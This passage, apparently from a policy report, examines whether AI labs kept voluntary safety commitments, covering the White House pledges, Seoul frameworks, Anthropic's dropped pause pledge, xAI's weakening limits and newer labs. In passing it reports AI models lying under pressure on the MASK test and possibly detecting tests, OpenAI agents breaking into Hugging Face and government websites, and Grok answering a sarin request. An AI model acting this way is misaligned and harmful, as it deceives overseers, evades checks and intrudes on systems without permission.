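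Anthropic spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The accusation of capture had shifted to Anthropic by October 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said it was running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering.

The details of Anthropic's proposal don't support him very well. In July 2025 it had proposed transparency rules for only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. A company trying to burden new rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. But under those cut-offs, a lab with no revenue could spend $900 million a year on a frontier model without having to disclose anything about it to the public.

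## Did companies keep the safety promises they made without a law?

After the 2023 hearings, the United States relied on companies' promises rather than licences, though for just under 15 months it also imposed a duty to report. Most of the largest developers published the safety policies they had promised, but the policies are vague. By mid-2026, four leading companies had weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

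### What took the place of a licence

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish each model's abilities and limits. Finally, they agreed to fund research on AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

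Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as good as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its word, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their commitments.

Five days after the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and develops good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance, but it doesn't inspect its members.

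President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the only binding measure in this group. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights, and what their red-teaming had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order did not require a model to pass any test. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on quarterly reports.

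The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Leading companies supported government testing of new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. But the institute had no legal right to see a model, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the large labs had not yet given it pre-release access.

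In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. This resembles a licence condition, except that the company writes the condition and decides whether it has met it.

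| Measure | Models covered | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Models more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries | Nobody in particular |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Members' frontier models | The members themselves |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The Commerce Department, from companies' reports |
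| Bletchley summit (November 2023) | New frontier models | Government institutes, if the company agreed |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Frontier models that could pose severe risks | The company, which had to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all" |

### What a safety framework contains

METR, one of the two organisations that later examined the Hugging Face intrusion, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks share a basic sequence, which is easiest to follow using one danger as an example, such as help with biological weapons.

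The framework first sets a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model gives a novice significant help in making a weapon. The developer then evaluates whether the model has reached it. A good framework specifies how often to test and how hard testers must try to draw out abilities the model does not show at first.

If the model has reached the threshold, the developer needs stronger security for the weights and stronger deployment safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. If the developer can't protect the model adequately, the conditions for stopping determine when it should halt deployment or further training.

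The remaining part, accountability, covers who makes these decisions, who can challenge them, what the company publishes and how it may change the policy. Accountability matters most when a model is close to a threshold, because the managers who would have to stop it are also responsible for selling it.

### The published record

Many companies missed the Seoul deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, names 11 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published theirs before Seoul. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and seven had published nothing comparable. The number with a published framework had reached 12 by December 2025.

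In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and co-authors turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on public evidence that they had met it. The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

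A zero means that Wang and co-authors found no public evidence. The company may have neglected security, or it may have protected its weights well without describing how. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, though a company could let an independent auditor confirm its measures without publishing them. The average also includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not known mainly for training frontier models, and some of the commitments hardly apply to them.

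*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published company safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

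| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies also have the least excuse. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, though any company can set one up or appoint a risk officer. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to measure the risk that a model will escape human control.

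No company scored 25 per cent or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, and have the company "consider" major steps such as pausing. This makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. For example, a company could truthfully claim to have considered a pause even if it held only a short meeting before releasing a dangerous model.

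Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. They recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They also compared a field a few years old with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. One of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to design the ideal framework they used. A score of 18 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a company is. The comparison between companies is more useful, because a company can't call a measure impractical if a competitor has already adopted it.

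The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. They drew on publications and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu, still had not published a framework.

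The institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement on the subject and whether the company took part in its survey. These are 2 of 37 indicators, so they probably don't explain the large differences between companies. A low grade also doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, since DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments.

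The more serious limit is that all three assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Wang and co-authors gave OpenAI their highest score, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment. Yet the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion began while the institute was collecting evidence, and the public learned of that behaviour only after the attack. A high score may mean that a company is open about its safety work without showing that the work succeeds.

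### Two labs that would each pause if the other did

A promise to stop is harder to keep than a promise to publish, and how hard depends on what competitors do. If two labs both suspect their next models are dangerous, each would like both to pause, but the worst outcome for either is to pause alone and fall behind. The numbers below show how good one lab considers each outcome, on an arbitrary scale.

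| | The other lab pauses | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 3 | 2 |

If the lab knows that its rival will pause, it should pause too, since 4 is better than 3. If it knows that the rival will continue, it should also continue. Usually it knows neither. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, then:

value of pausing = 4p

value of continuing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

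Pausing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p, the probability that the rival pauses, must be more than two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to pause will continue, because the expected value of continuing is 2.6 and that of pausing is 2.4. Both labs may reason this way and each end up with 2, although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

A joint pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. If a pause is useful only when everyone joins, and each of four rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, which is just too low.

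A believable promise to pause whatever others do would help these labs, because it would raise p to 1 for the rival, which would then want to pause too. But if continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the leader would win most of the customers, each lab would do better to continue whatever the other did. A lab that promised to pause would then give up the lead. Labs in that position need an outside penalty. A fine of 2.5 for continuing would be enough, because continuing would then be worth 2.5 if the rival paused and −0.5 if it did not, while pausing would be worth 4 and 0.

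### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

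Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

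An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the argument that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, less careful developers would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is in the position of the lab in the example that fears pausing alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop.

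Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which don't depend on what competitors do. It turned many stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promised a list of nonbinding safety goals and a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

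People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

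The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made commitments it could not go back on. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse. They argue that if Anthropic thinks the problem is that no company can stop alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

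Karnofsky is right that the old policy allowed revision, and none of these critics shows that Anthropic released a model the pledge would have blocked. But this is little comfort to anyone who relied on the pledge, because a promise that a company can rewrite just before it becomes hard to keep restrains the company only while it is easy to keep. The case fits the example of the two labs quite well, although a company that only wanted more revenue could have given the same explanation.

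The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a possible slowdown or pause. Each wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none offered to go first.

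In one later case, however, a company held back a model without waiting for its competitors. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. By then OpenAI's agents had gained access to government websites in Australia and the United States, so another incident could have hurt the company itself. A lab may stop alone when it expects to bear much of the damage, but it has less reason to when the damage would fall mostly on other people.

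### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest American promises are in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, agreed to by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

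Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both findings. The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments, and it applies during training as well as before release. But it is not a law and doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could hire an auditor that is easy to satisfy.

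On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. The public will be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the accord provides no penalty for missing them.

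In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in another pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

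### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body might open by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

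*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li Jia, 2026, in Chinese) is the fullest public account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and specify how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. Those specifications could fix much of the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticised. The organisers have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some.

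The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Li reports that a draft executive order stalled after Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This may explain why Meta could sign the White House accord, which lets every company choose its own auditor, while rejecting a common standard.

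SAFA's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA could assess them later if their models became capable enough. Li also reports a fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who would have little say in its standards. A new lab would face the same problem if customers or insurers began to expect SAFA's approval.

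The labs might avoid the problem in the two-lab example by agreeing to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei asked for a narrow exemption for safety standards. According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could protect the companies already in the lead.

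SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join and makes the Securities and Exchange Commission responsible for overseeing it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no description of SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a similar law, a lab that disliked SAFA's rules could refuse to join.

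## What have labs founded since 2023 promised, and what have they done?

New labs have mostly promised less than the established ones, and some have been slow to keep their promises. xAI finished its safety framework six months late, and about a week later it released a model that broke one of the framework's limits. Six well-funded labs founded since 2024 appear to have published no safety framework. At least one of them plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so promises about releases would hardly affect it.

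### xAI's plan for a curious AI

xAI started in July 2023 with 12 people, including Musk, and no products. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, report that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. They wanted to build AGI safely, with the overarching purpose of understanding the universe. One of them, Kyle Kosic, thought the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of companies might monopolise it.

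Musk's safety plan was to make the AI "maximally curious". He reasoned that such an AI would try to keep humanity around because the world is more interesting with people in it. He objected to programming morality directly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that a model trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argued that people would not be safe just because an AI found them interesting. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he noted, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and run experiments on both. It might also learn everything it wanted to know about people and move on to something else.

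He also argued that nobody knows how to give a model such a goal. Developers reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, but many goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever it explores. The model might come to value curiosity as people understand it, or it might come to value certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. In training, either goal would lead it to look for lost cities and probe distant moons. Once it was powerful enough, a model with the second goal might destroy the solar system, so that no atoms remained whose positions it could be uncertain about.

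Alexander preferred training models to follow orders. A developer can order an obedient model to be curious and tell it to stop if that goes badly, but a model trained from the start to be curious may not stop when told. Obedient models are also useful for ordinary work, so developers would have years to find faults in the method before it mattered most. On the worry that a model's morality could flip into its opposite, he pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen the training backfire.

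Obedience is also dangerous, because an obedient AI would follow a bad owner's orders. Alexander conceded that installing a goal was no harder for xAI than for anyone else, and that Musk's plan might be only a first draft. But the plan was a theory about how a future AI would behave, and it didn't commit xAI to any test, limit or date, so nobody could have caught the company breaking it.

### A draft framework and a missed deadline

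xAI never publicly agreed to the White House's first voluntary commitments (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Its initial absence is not surprising, because the commitments were announced little more than a week after xAI launched, but nine more companies joined later. xAI did sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

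xAI met that deadline with a draft. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that the framework would apply to "future models not currently in development", so it covered neither the Grok models already on the market nor any that the company was then building. The limits were mostly blanks. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, for example, the limit was "X%", with 65 per cent as an illustration, although GPT-4 had already scored 82.2 per cent. xAI may have meant the score after safeguards, but the draft doesn't make this clear.

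xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

### The release of Grok 4

Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream about its high benchmark scores on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI had promised at Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments, but it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and dangers that leading labs usually publish. In the same week, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised.

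Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI's release of Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". He admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reports, but thought those companies at least did something. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* also quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who joked that even DeepSeek's R1, a model with weak safeguards, at least sometimes made users work to get around them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

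The critics worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could see that the system card was missing. Hendrycks may well have been right that xAI tested the model, but outsiders can't tell whether a lab's tests were good if it publishes nothing about them.

Grok 4 also provided a small example of Alexander's point about goals. xAI wanted a truth-seeking model, but when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on political subjects such as the war in Gaza, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but because xAI had made it, it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new ones.

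At the end of July 2025, xAI agreed to sign one of the three chapters of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter xAI chose is the most useful one for safety. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

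### A limit that lasted a week

xAI (2025) published its finished framework on 20 August, together with a system card for Grok 4, six weeks after that model's release. The framework set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The MASK test asks a model a question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to give a particular answer. In one case, a tourist asks a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, the test counts the yes as a lie.

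AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that allowing a model to lie in up to half of cases on the MASK test is far too generous, partly because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, answered honestly in 14 per cent and avoided the question in the rest. It could have met xAI's condition without being honest any more often, by lying in 49 per cent of cases and avoiding the question in 37 per cent. A more serious objection is that MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to. A model with hidden aims of its own might answer honestly throughout because it had detected the test.

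About a week later, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9 per cent of cases. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of The Midas Project, reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework contains no such exception, and Gallagher thinks loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that carry out tasks. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49 per cent of cases, just under the limit.

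If AI Lab Watch is right about MASK, the high score is weak evidence of how dangerous the coding model was. It is much better evidence of whether xAI keeps its promises, because the company chose the test and set an easy limit, then did not apply that limit to a model it released within days.

There is also reason to doubt that the other condition worked well in practice. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful questions in its test. But AI Lab Watch found that, about a week after the framework came out, the model still complied with a direct request for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin. It began refusing soon afterwards. The questions in xAI's test may have been easier to recognise as harmful than the ones people ask.

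### New owners and vaguer limits

In February 2026 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI, and at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving. Musk described the departures as part of a reorganisation. Liberal.gr's *Executive Resignations and Criticism over Grok's Safety* (in Greek) relays The Verge's interviews with two former employees. One called safety a dead department at xAI, and the other claimed that Musk was actively trying to make Grok more unhinged. By then people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, some of real women and children.

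One engineer has since made complaints under his own name that resemble those of the anonymous former employees, who may hold grudges. Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). According to Știrile ProTV's *xAI, Elon Musk's Company, Accused of Illegally Firing an Engineer* (in Romanian), he says he lost his job in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. By his account, Musk wanted rigorous safety tests, and another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, repeatedly turned down requests for more safeguards. These are allegations, and neither company had commented when the suit became public.

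The Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its 2026 index. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breached limit to decisions about releasing a model. On 30 June, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, xAI (2026) adopted a new framework that partly answers the second criticism. The company now promises to carry out a full assessment at least once a year, and to develop or release a model only if the risks are acceptable. But xAI itself decides whether they are, and the framework's sections on weapons and loss of control no longer give figures that an outsider could check.

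| | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only those not yet in development | Models such as Grok | Frontier models such as Grok |
| Lying under pressure | "X%", for example under 50% | Under 50% | No figure in the section on loss of control |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | "X%" on several tests, with examples | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No figure in the section on weapons |
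| If running a system makes a catastrophe materially more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |

The change from "would" to "may" turned a promise into an option. Over 16 months, xAI's framework came to cover more models and describe more procedures, while the parts that could have embarrassed the company became weaker. Partway through that period, in December 2025, xAI added a statement that the framework complied with California's new law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025), so the company was by then writing for a regulator as well as the public.

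The company's name has also changed. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October, give the legal name as SpaceXAI LLC. Finding out who is responsible for xAI's signature at Seoul now means tracing the company through a merger with the social network X, a sale to SpaceX and a new name. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)).

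### Inflection, Mistral and Magic

Inflection AI was the youngest company in the first White House group. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), it promised to test all its technology with outside experts, keep a public list of its product's known limitations, and share what it learned about dangerous abilities with companies and governments. It also promised a paper on the safety of its systems and hoped these voluntary steps would lead to comprehensive regulation.

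Eight months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff of about 70. Inflection became a smaller company selling AI to businesses. Its promises still applied, but most of the people who would have kept them had left. Because Microsoft had made the same White House commitments, the public probably lost little. If the team had gone to xAI, which had not yet signed anything, no public commitment would have covered its work.

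Inflection signed the Seoul commitments that May, but METR lists it among the signatories that had not published a framework. This matters less if the company has stopped training frontier models. The case still shows that a company's promise can lose most of its value when the staff leave, even if no one breaks it.

Mistral published the weights of its first model in September 2023, eight months before it signed the Seoul commitments. It wrote at the time that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Mistral couldn't recall those copies, so no later promise could apply to them. In February 2025 The Midas Project named the company among the signatories that had fallen short of their commitments (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). By June 2026 Mistral still had no full framework, and the Future of Life Institute had ranked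 it last of nine companies and criticised its leaders for consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral had promised to publish a framework. It could argue that its models are less dangerous because they are behind the frontier, but that might justify a short framework with few immediate duties rather than no framework.

Magic, a small start-up that builds AI for programming, made much better written commitments. Its policy ties its duties to how well its models perform on tests. Magic promised that, before deploying a frontier coding model, it would develop detailed tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves, and help with biological weapons. This is sensible for a small company because it puts off the expensive work until the models are good enough to need it.

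METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looked for nine elements in twelve companies' policies in March 2025. Magic's policy had seven, including conditions for halting development. xAI's draft had five and gave no conditions for halting anything. METR recorded only what the policies contained, so the comparison doesn't show whether Magic would halt development. xAI had far more money than Magic, so a lack of resources does not explain why its draft had fewer elements.

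### The labs founded since 2024

Investors and journalists call the newest research companies "neolabs". Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product.

The table covers six of the best-known labs. The dates and amounts come mainly from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which the forecasting company FutureSearch published in August 2026 and has since updated.

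| Lab and best-known founder | Founded | Money raised | Models released | Safety framework | White House or Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | June 2024 | About $8 billion | None | None found | None found |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | February 2025 | More than $2 billion | Inkling | None found | None found |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, with open weights | None found | None found |
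| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | None found | None found | None found |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | None found | None found | None found |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | August 2026 | First round still open in August 2026 | None found | None found | None found |

"None found" means that something may exist but we did not find it. For frameworks, this is based on METR's lists. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve companies with a policy, none of them in this table. A lab could have published one since, and Discovery Loop did not exist when that edition came out.

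Only Reflection existed when the first companies signed at Seoul. The others could not have signed then, but they haven't joined since either, though Magic and three other companies have. A newcomer may see little reason to join, since it would give up some freedom and invite critics to check its conduct, and nobody penalises it for staying out.

Some of these labs have made their own promises. Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities while building it. Thinking Machines promised at its launch to prevent misuse of its released models and to share its safety methods with other developers. Neither promise includes a test of whether the lab has kept it. Safe Superintelligence may be sincere, but there is no agreed way to measure whether safety is ahead of capabilities, and the lab has about 50 staff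 and no product, so outsiders have very little to examine.

### When they might reach the frontier

FutureSearch forecast when each of the six labs would first have a frontier model. It defined a frontier model as one in the top five of a recognised index or, if the lab releases nothing, one that credible reporting and independent experts place at that level.

| Lab | Middle forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
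| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The middle dates make the question look remote, but the early ends of the ranges do not. The ranges seem to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which would give each lab about a one-in-ten chance of getting there by its early date. All six early dates fall by September 2030. If each lab had only a 10 per cent chance by then, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be

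1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47.

So the chance would be close to even. Ten per cent is surely too low by that point for the three labs with middle dates in 2031 and early 2032, which raises the figure. But the labs' chances are linked, since all six could fail together if investors lost interest in AI, and that lowers it.

FutureSearch draws a different conclusion from these forecasts, expecting OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious". It thinks investors in neolabs are betting against this. FutureSearch has long expected fast progress, and it co-wrote the timeline forecasts for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. If it is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises matter far more than any newcomer's.

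However, FutureSearch defines "frontier" relative to the leading labs, so a lab can reach a fixed level of danger without ever entering the top five. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models on one index when it came out. FutureSearch has a low opinion of Inkling, but if the leaders keep improving quickly, a model in thirteenth place a few years from now could be more capable than anything on sale today. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late for deciding when a lab needs a safety framework.

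### Promises that take effect at release

If Safe Superintelligence signed all the commitments of 2023 and 2024, it would have to protect its unreleased weights, publish a framework, and stop development if it could not keep to its own risk limits. But the White House commitments tie outside testing and public reports to a model's release. If the lab kept to its plan of releasing nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, it would not have to do either for years.

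Company frameworks often work the same way. Both numerical limits in xAI's August 2025 framework were conditions for "system deployment", and the company planned to share test results when it released major new models. AI Lab Watch complained that the framework left unclear whether deployment included internal use. If it didn't, a lab with no public products could adopt the same framework and comply fully without running any tests.

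Releasing nothing prevents some harm, because strangers can't use an unreleased model to make sexual images of children or ask it about nerve agents. But someone could still steal the model, and its developer could lose control of it, as OpenAI did with the models that broke into Hugging Face. Some new labs also intend to use their models heavily in-house. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a 2026 start-up that wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research.

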